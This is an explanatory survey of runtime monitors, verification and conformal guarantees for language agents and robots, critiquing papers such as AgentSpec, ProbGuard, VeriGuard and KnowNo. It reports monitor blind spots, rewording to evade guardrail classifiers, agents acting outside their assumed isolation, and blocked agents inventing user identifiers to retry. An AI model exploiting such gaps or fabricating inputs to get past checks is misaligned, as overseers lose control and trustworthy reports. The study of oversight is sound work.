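Random sampling can support a limited guarantee about text. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates which outputs a user can get from a model by prompting it. The experimenter chooses a starting text, a distribution of user requests, a number of turns and a measure of the output, such as a formality score from 0 to 1. The toolkit divides the measure's range into N bins and records which bins the sampled conversations reach.

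Its guarantee covers every bin that a conversation reaches with probability at least p. The chance that m independent conversations all miss such a bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

The theorem also requires m to be at least N. With 10 bins and both p and δ at 5%, 104 conversations are enough. When the researchers checked this by repeating the procedure 200 times on one model, about 40 conversations would have been enough.

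The required sample size grows quickly as p shrinks. An example in the paper, with toxicity scores in eight bins, p = 0.1% and δ = 5%, gives a sample size of 2,204. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula requires 5,073. With 2,204 conversations, the guaranteed confidence is only 12%, not 95%.

A second theorem estimates which bins a user can reach from at least a proportion 1 − α of starting texts. The estimate includes only the bins reached from every sampled starting text. With α = 10% and the paper's other settings, a task with 10 bins needs at least 57 starting texts and roughly 12,500 conversations in total.

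Models often failed at simple requests. Without examples in the prompt, none of three small models covered the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. However, Gemma3-4B could not reliably produce both even and odd numbers on request. A model that can reach every value also may not give users the value they ask for. Two image models could produce the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

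These experiments test whether users can get the outputs they want, but an overseer usually wants to know that nobody can get a certain output. An empty bin is weak evidence of that, because an output with a probability of 1% has a 35% chance of never appearing in 104 conversations. Also, a person trying to extract harmful text will not draw requests from the experimenter's distribution. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to new inputs, starting texts or measures. Their method therefore produces another average-case envelope, although its error bound, unlike BRT-Align's predictions, doesn't depend on a network having learned anything correctly.

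### Proofs about guardrail classifiers

Companies often run a *guardrail classifier* alongside a language model to detect harmful prompts or replies. If someone could prove that the classifier catches all harmful text, the model's own behaviour would matter much less. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted a small part of such a proof.

They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last step of each. That step takes a list of numbers x, which the classifier has computed from the text. It calculates z = w·x + b, with fixed weights w and a constant b, and converts z to a score between 0 and 1 that rises with z. The researchers collected x for 10,000 known toxic texts and drew a box around the resulting points. If the lowest score in the box is above the classifier's threshold, the classifier labels every point in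 it toxic.

The lowest score in the box is at the point that has the lower end of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper end of each coordinate with a negative weight. Suppose z = x₁ − 0.5x₂ and the classifier flags text when z is above 0. Two toxic texts at (1, 0) and (3, 4) both have z = 1, so the classifier flags them. The box around them also contains (1, 4), where z = −1, so the proof fails there, although perhaps no text corresponds to that point.

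Kezins and colleagues rotated their boxes to fit the data more closely and also tried several smaller boxes per classifier. Every configuration still contained a point that the classifier would miss. They can't turn such points back into text, but they found that some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so any box containing one of those texts was bound to fail. The failures are therefore real, but simply running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed them.

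A probabilistic version of the method fits bell curves to the toxic points and calculates how much of their probability lies above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. A more cautious threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the method then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

The percentages describe the fitted curves and may not match the classifier's performance on text. For example, the Llama classifier's figure was 80%, but it caught all 100 toxic texts in the same test. A proof of this type covers only toxicity and only the last step. An attacker can reword a request so that the earlier layers place it outside the region where the proof applies.

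### From text to effects

Even a perfect bound on a model's text would not limit most of what a language agent can do. A command that deletes a customer database contains no offensive words, and neither does a polite email with a confidential file attached. Whether they cause harm depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the database has a backup and who receives the email.

Tools also disrupt the dynamics that BRT-Align relies on. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that tool results enter the model's prompt. If an agent opens a web page, a stranger may have written the next thousand tokens of its input, and a value computed before the page arrived can't reflect them.

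Harm can also build up over steps that look acceptable one at a time. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches customer records, reads emails containing personal details, saves them to a working file, then sends the raw data out with the summary. A monitor that checked each step separately might approve all of them.

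Their alternative tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Combinations of these give 60 states, which they group into five risk levels from "safe" to "violated". From 285 recorded runs, they estimated the probability of moving between levels at each step. Raising the matrix of these probabilities to the power h gives the chance of a violation within h steps. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from every level.

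On 72 further runs, the resulting monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

A much simpler rule, which flagged every communication and data-handling run without examining its steps, could probably have matched the monitor. In the full dataset, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of the other 157 runs did. The test runs were a fifth of the data, with the same proportions. The simpler rule should therefore have caught 36 of the 38 violations in the test runs and raised 4 false alarms among the 34 safe runs, exactly as the monitor did.

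The labels are also crude. The software recorded that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email said, so an agent that removed the personal details could still count as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori also find that every agent eventually violates safety if left unsupervised, but this result comes more from their model, which has no state for finishing the task, than from the agents' behavior.

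### Reachability over tool calls

A tighter bound should hold for any model, including one that nobody has tested. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) derives such a bound by applying reachability to an agent's environment instead of its text. Engineers choose a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it is in a protected directory. The answers make up the state s. A filter lists the types of tool call that the agent may make in each state, and always allows it to halt and hand over to a person.

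Let V_k(s) be the highest possible chance of irreversible harm within k more calls. It is 1 in a state where the harm has already happened and 0 after a halt. In any other state,

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state s′. The maximum allows for a model that always picks the most dangerous permitted call. The bound therefore survives a change of model, whereas BRT-Align has to learn a new value function for each one.

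The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs, with an allowance for sampling error that can be large. Suppose a type of call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the certificate has to cover 50 combinations of state and call with 95% confidence. After 1,000 logged calls without harm, the formula still allows a 6% chance of harm on the next one. Reducing this to 0.1% would take about 3.8 million logged calls. To keep the total risk low, the filter will usually have to forbid such calls.

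In a file-system sandbox, Baheri and Wei ran seven controllers behind the filter, six of them built on open language models, and recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as accurate certified the system as safe and then failed, because the logs contained no example of one hazard.

The guarantee depends on the engineers' description of the environment. The engineers must list every possible result of each call, since leaving one out invalidates the bound. The chosen facts must also contain everything in the history that affects what happens next. If they omit some of it, and the outcome probabilities vary with the omitted history by at most η (the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes), the bound on harm over T calls rises by at most Tη/2.

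These conditions suit a file system, where a delete command has the same effect whoever sends it. They suit email much less well, because "a message has been sent" describes both a meeting reminder and a forged invoice, and nobody can list everything a recipient might do next.

The certificate also covers only a single task of limited length. Suppose an agent saves customers' addresses to a shared folder in one session and publishes the folder as asked in the next. If the recorded facts reset between sessions, neither session reaches an unsafe state. The overseer can carry the facts over, but then the bound has to cover all the sessions together. People's behavior also changes over that time. An employee who has approved fifty correct requests from an agent may approve the next one without reading it, and probabilities estimated from the first fifty would then be wrong.

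## Runtime monitors for aircraft and language agents

A *runtime monitor* is a component that watches a system as it runs and blocks, alters or replaces actions that would break a rule. The check on GPT-4o's plans for the wheeled robot and Baheri and Wei's filter on tool calls were both runtime monitors. A monitor only has to detect, before a step takes effect, that the step would leave the envelope, so neither of these had to predict what the language model would do next.

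Fighter jets have flown with such monitors for more than a decade. Those for language agents are newer, and most evidence about them comes from benchmarks.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

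Any rule that it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run on its own, since the monitor sees only one.
- Once a partial run breaks the rule, no later step can put it right. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to halt the program.

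Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A monitor that can only halt a run, based on what has happened so far, can enforce safety properties and no others.

Such a monitor can enforce the rule that a program never sends a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. From then on, it halts the program at any attempt to send a message. It doesn't need information about the message's contents or the program's reason for sending it.

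No such monitor can enforce the rule that nobody is denied a resource forever, because this is a liveness property, which no partial run can violate.

Schneider adds that the converse is false, because some safety properties can't be enforced by any monitor. A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can prevent the step that breaks it. It can't enforce "Every request gets an answer within an hour", for example, because it can't stop time from passing, and halting a slow program doesn't produce an answer.

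Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce somewhat more properties. Suppose a shopping program must eventually pay for everything it takes. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this rule, because the program may take an item before paying for it, and halting in between would break the rule. A monitor that can delay actions can hold back the first action until the program tries to pay, then let both through. Databases do something similar when they commit either all the changes in a transaction or none.

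Information leaks are harder to rule out. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file, then books a meeting for the morning instead of the afternoon. The booking reveals something about the file if the agent would have chosen a different time had the file been different. No monitor of this kind can check that, because it depends on a run that never happened. The overseer has to enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading a file, even though this also blocks harmless messages.

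### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Halting the controls of an aircraft in flight would cause a crash, so engineers pair the monitor with a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, normally flies the aircraft. When the monitor detects an approaching violation, such as a predicted path that runs into the ground, a switch gives control to a simpler backup. Engineers have to verify the backup and the switching logic, but not the complex controller.

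Timing the switch is the hard part. The system has to switch to the backup before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup can't save it. If it switches much earlier, it takes control from a pilot who was in no danger.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system combines navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

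A simplified calculation shows what the switching rule has to work out. For an aircraft diving at a constant speed v and an angle γ below the horizontal, a pull-up at n g uses up a height of

(v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1)),

where g is 9.8 m/s². At 200 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up takes about 134 metres from a 30-degree dive and 480 metres from a 60-degree dive. Each second spent rolling upright first adds another 100 or 173 metres. The system must act before the aircraft has less height than this above the terrain ahead, with some margin for errors in the map and the navigation.

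The formula does not include the pilot's intentions, and the system works the same way whether the pilot is distracted or unconscious. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who blacked out under high g-forces and survived because the system took over. But pilots also fly low on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would give them a reason to override it. Air Combat Command's design requirements therefore include activating only when necessary.

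Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Such totals depend partly on judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited the software with three saves in another fighter, the F-22, but Lockheed Martin considered only one definite.

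The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the official totals count only successes, so nobody can use them to calculate the system's failure rate in service.

The F-16 is a favourable case for a monitor. The ground is mapped and doesn't move, the aircraft takes time to reach it, and one standard manoeuvre gets the aircraft out of most dangerous situations. A language agent usually has no such manoeuvre. Its monitor can block an action or stop the task, but stopping isn't always safe. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than never starting the move or letting the agent finish.

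### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules for agents. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and an enforcement action. The trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. If all the conditions are true when the trigger occurs, AgentSpec stops the task, asks a person, carries out a fixed action or makes the language model reconsider.

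One of the rules in the paper concerns programs that fetch content from unfamiliar websites. In plain English, it reads:

- Trigger: the agent is about to run a Python program.
- First condition: the program contacts a site that is not on an approved list.
- Second condition: the program outputs what it received.
- Enforcement: a person inspects the program.

Suppose a code agent writes a short Python program that downloads a page from an unlisted site and prints it. The agent then calls the Python interpreter to run the program. AgentSpec intercepts the call, which matches the trigger, and checks the two conditions. Both are true, so AgentSpec prompts a person to inspect the program. If the person approves, the program runs; otherwise, the task ends.

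If the site had been on the approved list, the program would have run without any question. It would also have run if it had executed the downloaded page without printing anything, because the second condition would then be false. The conditions cover only the program's source code, and the researchers acknowledge that tracking how data moves through a program would make the check more accurate.

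Researchers tested AgentSpec with hand-written rules in three settings. In the first, they gave a code agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and let those run.

The paper's headline claim is that AgentSpec stops more than 90% of unsafe programs, but it flagged only 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The higher figure seems to exclude two categories in which none of the agent's programs contained the requested bug. Without those categories, AgentSpec flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Of the 31 it did not flag, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities.

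The second setting was a simulated household robot. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules, it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios by stopping the robot whenever it was about to pour liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet.

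In the third setting, a simulated self-driving system called Apollo used six rules and obeyed the relevant traffic law in every run of eight scenarios. Apollo is not a language agent, so this result shows that the same rules can govern other kinds of controller.

Evaluating the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for a program and 1 millisecond for a household action, while the agents' tasks took an average of 25 and 10 seconds, respectively. When a rule requires asking a person, the check takes as long as the person needs to respond.

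The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. Their results therefore show that a monitor can stop hazards someone has already described, but are much weaker evidence that it can stop hazards nobody has thought of.

### Estimating the risk ahead

A rule that reacts to the next action may react too late, as when a car is already too close to a wall to stop. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) therefore estimates the chance that a run will later become unsafe. Its main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove is fine, and so is fetching a package from the front door, but doing both can start a fire.

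ProbGuard uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Consider a chain with three states, all with the stove on. In K the robot is in the kitchen, in A it is away, and in U it has been away for too long. Suppose that recorded runs give these probabilities for each step:

| From | To K | To A | To U |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| K | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
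| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Within one step, the chance of reaching U is 0 from K and 0.2 from A. Within two steps, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from K, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.26 from A. The same calculation for three steps gives 0.084 from K and 0.298 from A. The chance of staying safe for three steps is therefore 91.6% in the kitchen and 70.2% away from it. If the overseer requires at least 90%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, but if the overseer requires only 70%, it does not intervene yet.

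ProbGuard normally considers the whole remaining run instead of three steps, so its chains also need a state in which the task is over. It learns the probabilities by counting. In the paper's stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps, and in 31 of those cases it turned the stove on next, which gives a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard can also add one to the count of every physically possible step to avoid treating rare events as impossible.

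When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below the threshold, ProbGuard either stops the task or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The researchers tested both on a household agent:

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the task | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the task | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
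| Stop the task | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the task | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At a similar rate of completed tasks, warning the agent worked much better than stopping the task, probably because a warned robot can turn off the stove and carry on. But the agent can ignore a warning, so ProbGuard enforces a rule, in Schneider's sense, only when it stops the task.

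In the driving results, the threshold strongly affected both warning times and false alarms. When the required chance of staying safe was 30%, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning times ranged from 0.01 seconds before the violation in one scenario to 15.84 seconds in another. When the requirement was 70%, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

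The researchers learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that estimating the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and, under a stronger form of the guarantee, 530 to about 100,000 for the household agent. Even then, the estimate would hold only if the chosen states captured everything relevant about the past and the agent kept behaving as it did in the recorded runs. Unlike Baheri and Wei's certificate, ProbGuard provides an average-case envelope for one agent, and a new model requires new runs.

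### Verifying the policy first

The rules can contain mistakes. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove some of them before the monitor is used. A user describes a policy in ordinary language, such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model turns it into a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with a formal statement of what the function must do. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous and runs automatically generated tests. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets the formal statement for every permitted input. If the proof fails, the language model uses the verifier's error report to revise the code.

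When the agent proposes an action, another language model call reads it and fills in the function's inputs. The proof does not cover this step, so it can be correct even when the inputs are wrong. In an example from the system's own instructions, the agent is about to email two people, one identified by address and the other only as "Dona Jhonson", and the extracted list of recipients contains dona@example.com, which appears to be a guess. If the email actually goes to an outside address, the function will have approved the wrong input.

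Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four language models on a benchmark of attacks against agents. Without a defence, 50% to 64% of the attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none did. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but the agents' task completion rate was 12 to 23 percentage points lower.

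The proof had no measurable effect on these results. In a test that added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the generated policy reduced the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. The questions about ambiguity and the automatic tests then reduced it to zero before the verifier was added. The proof may still be useful because it covers inputs outside the benchmark.

The response to a violation mattered more. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the suspicious tool call let the agent complete 44.6% of tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because nothing prevented the agent from going ahead. Blocking the call and also asking for a new plan in this way stopped every attack and let the agent complete 63.3% of tasks.

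### After the monitor says no

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on writing, checking and enforcing rules for agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature form of enforcement, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. Their main figure for its effect, a 65% reduction in unsafe actions, is ProbGuard's result with warnings. They rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine principal claims as very low, so further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers.

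One of those seven claims is that blocking unsafe actions can leave very few tasks done properly. In a study of simulated customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them at an authentication check, the agents made up user identifiers and tried again. The study's name for this loss is the "verifier tax". It tested only two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated the exact figures.

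In other studies, however, enforcing rules increased task success. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that intervenes while the model is writing a tool call and makes it produce a permitted call instead. In their tests, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that simple checks before each action can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. Some forbidden actions silently corrupt a database and make the task impossible to finish, so blocking them helps the agent as well as the overseer.

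How much a monitor reduces task completion therefore depends largely on whether the agent has a permitted way to finish the task, and whether it finds that way after a refusal. An overseer who measures only the share of bad actions blocked will miss this. Dantas and colleagues recommend measuring the share of tasks completed both correctly and without a violation.

### Harm from permitted steps

A rule that blocks any payment above £500 still lets an agent make ten payments of £499. A limit on the running total would catch this, and such a rule is enforceable under Schneider's theorem because a monitor may remember everything that has happened so far. Monitors can enforce rules about sequences, but someone has to think of the dangerous sequence in advance.

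The monitor's records also have to contain the facts that the rule depends on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied a monitor for multi-step rules to two existing agent benchmarks and concluded that the monitor's value depends as much on what the records contain as on what the rule language can express. Dhodapkar and Pishori's records, for example, did not show what an agent's emails said. A monitor with such records has to either block every email after the agent reads sensitive data or let some leaks through.

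Several agents can also cause harm together while each obeys its own rules. Suppose two agents may each spend up to £5,000 from the same account. Each agent's monitor can enforce its limit while the account loses £10,000. Schneider shows that several monitors used together enforce all of their rules, but a limit on total spending is a separate rule, and enforcing it requires a monitor that tracks both agents' payments.

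### Actions outside the monitored channel

A monitor can block only the actions that pass through it. AgentSpec intercepts an agent's action just before LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, carries it out. If the action is to run a Python program, AgentSpec examines the code first. Once running, the program might start other programs, open network connections or schedule a job for the following day without going back through LangChain.

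This problem is smaller for the F-16 because the pilot's commands reach the control surfaces through the flight computer. The overseer of a language agent has to create a similar bottleneck, for example by running the agent on a machine whose only network connection goes through the monitor. The monitor's guarantee then depends on the isolation as well as the rules.

That assumption can fail. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a July evaluation had acted outside their assumed isolation. A monitor can't log actions that never pass through it, so its log can be clean whether the agent obeyed the rules or bypassed the monitor to break them. Overseers therefore have to test the isolation separately.

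### Rules that miss the intent

A monitor enforces only the rules someone wrote, even if it observes every action. One of AgentSpec's example rules requires confirmation before an agent transfers money to anyone outside the user's family. If the user asks the agent to send $100 to a son and the agent sends $1,000, the rule does not apply, because it checks only who the recipient is.

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 model write them from descriptions of the risks and some examples. The resulting rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper gives 95.56% both as the rules' precision (the share of their interventions that were justified) and as the share of risky cases they stopped. The second description conflicts with the reported recall of 70.96%, since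 recall is the share of risky cases stopped.

Some rules were too broad and others too narrow. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A rule about heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle full of wine. Rules to protect important system files covered the files named in the examples but not similar ones. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

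Translation into more formal languages has produced worse results. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models described planning tasks in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o's descriptions were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model and a planning task isn't a safety rule, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models would translate a company's policies. But the gap between valid form and correct meaning matters for any automatic check, because a verifier that works from a wrong description can find no violations in a dangerous plan.

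A proof doesn't remove this problem. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's proofs are only as good as the formal statements that the language model writes, so a user has to check that those statements match what they meant. Users who can't read formal statements need some other way to find mistakes.

An overseer can test a new rule by running it over a month of recorded actions and looking at what it would have blocked. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, compares several similar systems and notes that none of them replays behaviour in this way before deployment. A replay would have exposed the problem with the ban on pouring the first time the robot watered a plant. It would be much less likely to expose the gap in the rule about kettles, because the records would have to include someone heating wine.

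## Conformal prediction for planners and agents

If an overseer has a month of recorded actions and someone labels the right answer in each case, *conformal prediction* can turn any model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance or understand how the model works. The method does assume exchangeability, which means that the order of past and future cases must not matter.

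### The 90th smallest score

The usual version is *split conformal prediction*, which *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a wrapper around a finished model. It uses a set of *calibration* cases kept out of the model's training.

Suppose the model gives each possible answer a probability. The score of an answer is 1 minus its probability, so a high score means that the model finds the answer unlikely. The overseer computes the score of the right answer in each of n calibration cases and sorts the results. For an error target α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

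k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 cases and an error target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. For each new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

This works because, under exchangeability and with no ties, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when sorted with the 99 calibration scores. If its rank is 90 or less, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score and the set contains the right answer. If its rank is 91 or more, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, and the set misses the right answer. The chance of *coverage*, meaning that the set contains the right answer, is therefore exactly 90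 in 100. Ties can only increase it.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives many right answers a low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. In the extreme case, a set contains every possible answer, so it always includes the right one but is useless.

The number of calibration cases limits how small the error target can be. With 99 cases and a target of 0.5%, k is 100, but there is no 100th score, so the set has to contain everything. The smallest usable target is 1/(n + 1), or 1% for 99 cases. Bounding the rate of much rarer failures requires either far more cases or extrapolation.

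### An average over cases

A coverage of 90% is an average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of request. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% are unusual. A system whose sets contain the right answer for 99% of the routine requests and 9% of the unusual ones has an overall coverage of 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%. The guarantee holds, but someone with an unusual request can't rely on the 90% figure.

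The 90% is also an average over the calibration samples that the overseer might have drawn. By chance, some samples contain too many easy cases and produce too low a threshold. With 99 cases, about 6% of samples give a threshold whose true coverage is below 85%. An overseer who calibrates once and then uses the system for a year has only one sample and can't tell whether it is among that 6%.

### A robot that asks for help

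*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. For example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model is then given the five options as a lettered multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to the letters provide the scores.

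The system, KnowNo, keeps every option that passes the conformal threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if none is right. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the right plan whenever the set contains it, so the guarantee on coverage also holds for success.

Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the specific calibration set they had, rather than an average over all possible sets, so they calibrated to a lower error rate than their target. They used 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. With that many cases, their formula requires calibrating to an error rate of about 11% to be 99% confident that the actual rate is below 15%.

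KnowNo was tested with Google's PaLM 2 model on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and on a robot arm that sorted toy food in several steps.

| Task | Method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
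| Food sorting | Never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The share of right plans was slightly above the target in both experiments. The share of completed kitchen tasks was not above the target, because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and the robot can still fail to carry out the right plan, for example by dropping the bowl. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly.

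In 100 kitchen tasks, KnowNo would ask about 67 questions to correct roughly 25 plans. A simpler method, which adds options until their total probability reaches a chosen level, needed 81 questions for the same share of right plans. KnowNo's guarantee still held with GPT-3.5, a worse model that favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content, because the person helped more often. With that model, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases.

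That person also has to stay reliable, which Ren and colleagues assumed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who misses more as the number of requests grows. In the model, asking about every action lets more dangerous actions through than asking about a well-chosen share of them. The result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't based on measurements of real reviewers, but a robot that asks for help in 92% of trials seems a likely place to find the effect.

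### Several steps in a row

Sorting food takes several decisions, and each one changes what the robot sees next, so the steps of one task are not exchangeable. Even if they were independent, a 90% chance of coverage at each of five steps would give only a 59% chance of coverage at all five.

Ren and colleagues dealt with this by treating each whole task as one case in the calibration set. The model's confidence in a task is the lowest probability it gives to the right option at any step. If that confidence passes the threshold set by calibration, so does the probability of the right option at every step. The robot can therefore apply the threshold one step at a time, without seeing the later steps. Labelling 400 such tasks took about four hours.

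A language agent that searches for information must also decide when to stop. MiCP, a method from Zhou and colleagues, divides the error target among the turns at which the agent might answer. In the simplest form of this idea, allowances of 4%, 2%, 2%, 1% and 1% over five turns limit the total error to 10%, regardless of how errors at different turns are related. MiCP searches for the division that best separates questions the agent can already answer from those that need more work.

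MiCP's guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because if none of the agent's sampled answers is right, the set only has to contain "Can't Answer". An agent that never finds a right answer could therefore meet a 90% target by returning "Can't Answer" every time. That may be the safest behaviour available, but it means coverage alone doesn't measure how useful the agent is.

### Certificates from fifty human checks

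Many overseers can use a model only through its provider's interface, which may not show any probabilities. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses repeated answers instead. The overseer asks the system the same question, say, ten times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the most frequent answer. The overseer does this for 50 to 100 questions, and a person marks each top answer right or wrong. If c of the n top answers are right, the system's *reliability level* is c/(n + 1).

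For example, 48 right answers out of 50 give a level of 48/51, or 94.1%. In Mouzouni's tests, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on grade-school mathematics and 96.8% on a test of common misconceptions. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8% on the mathematics and 66.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge. The human checks exposed errors in the weaker model that repeated sampling alone would have missed, because a model with a systematic misconception gives the same wrong answer every time.

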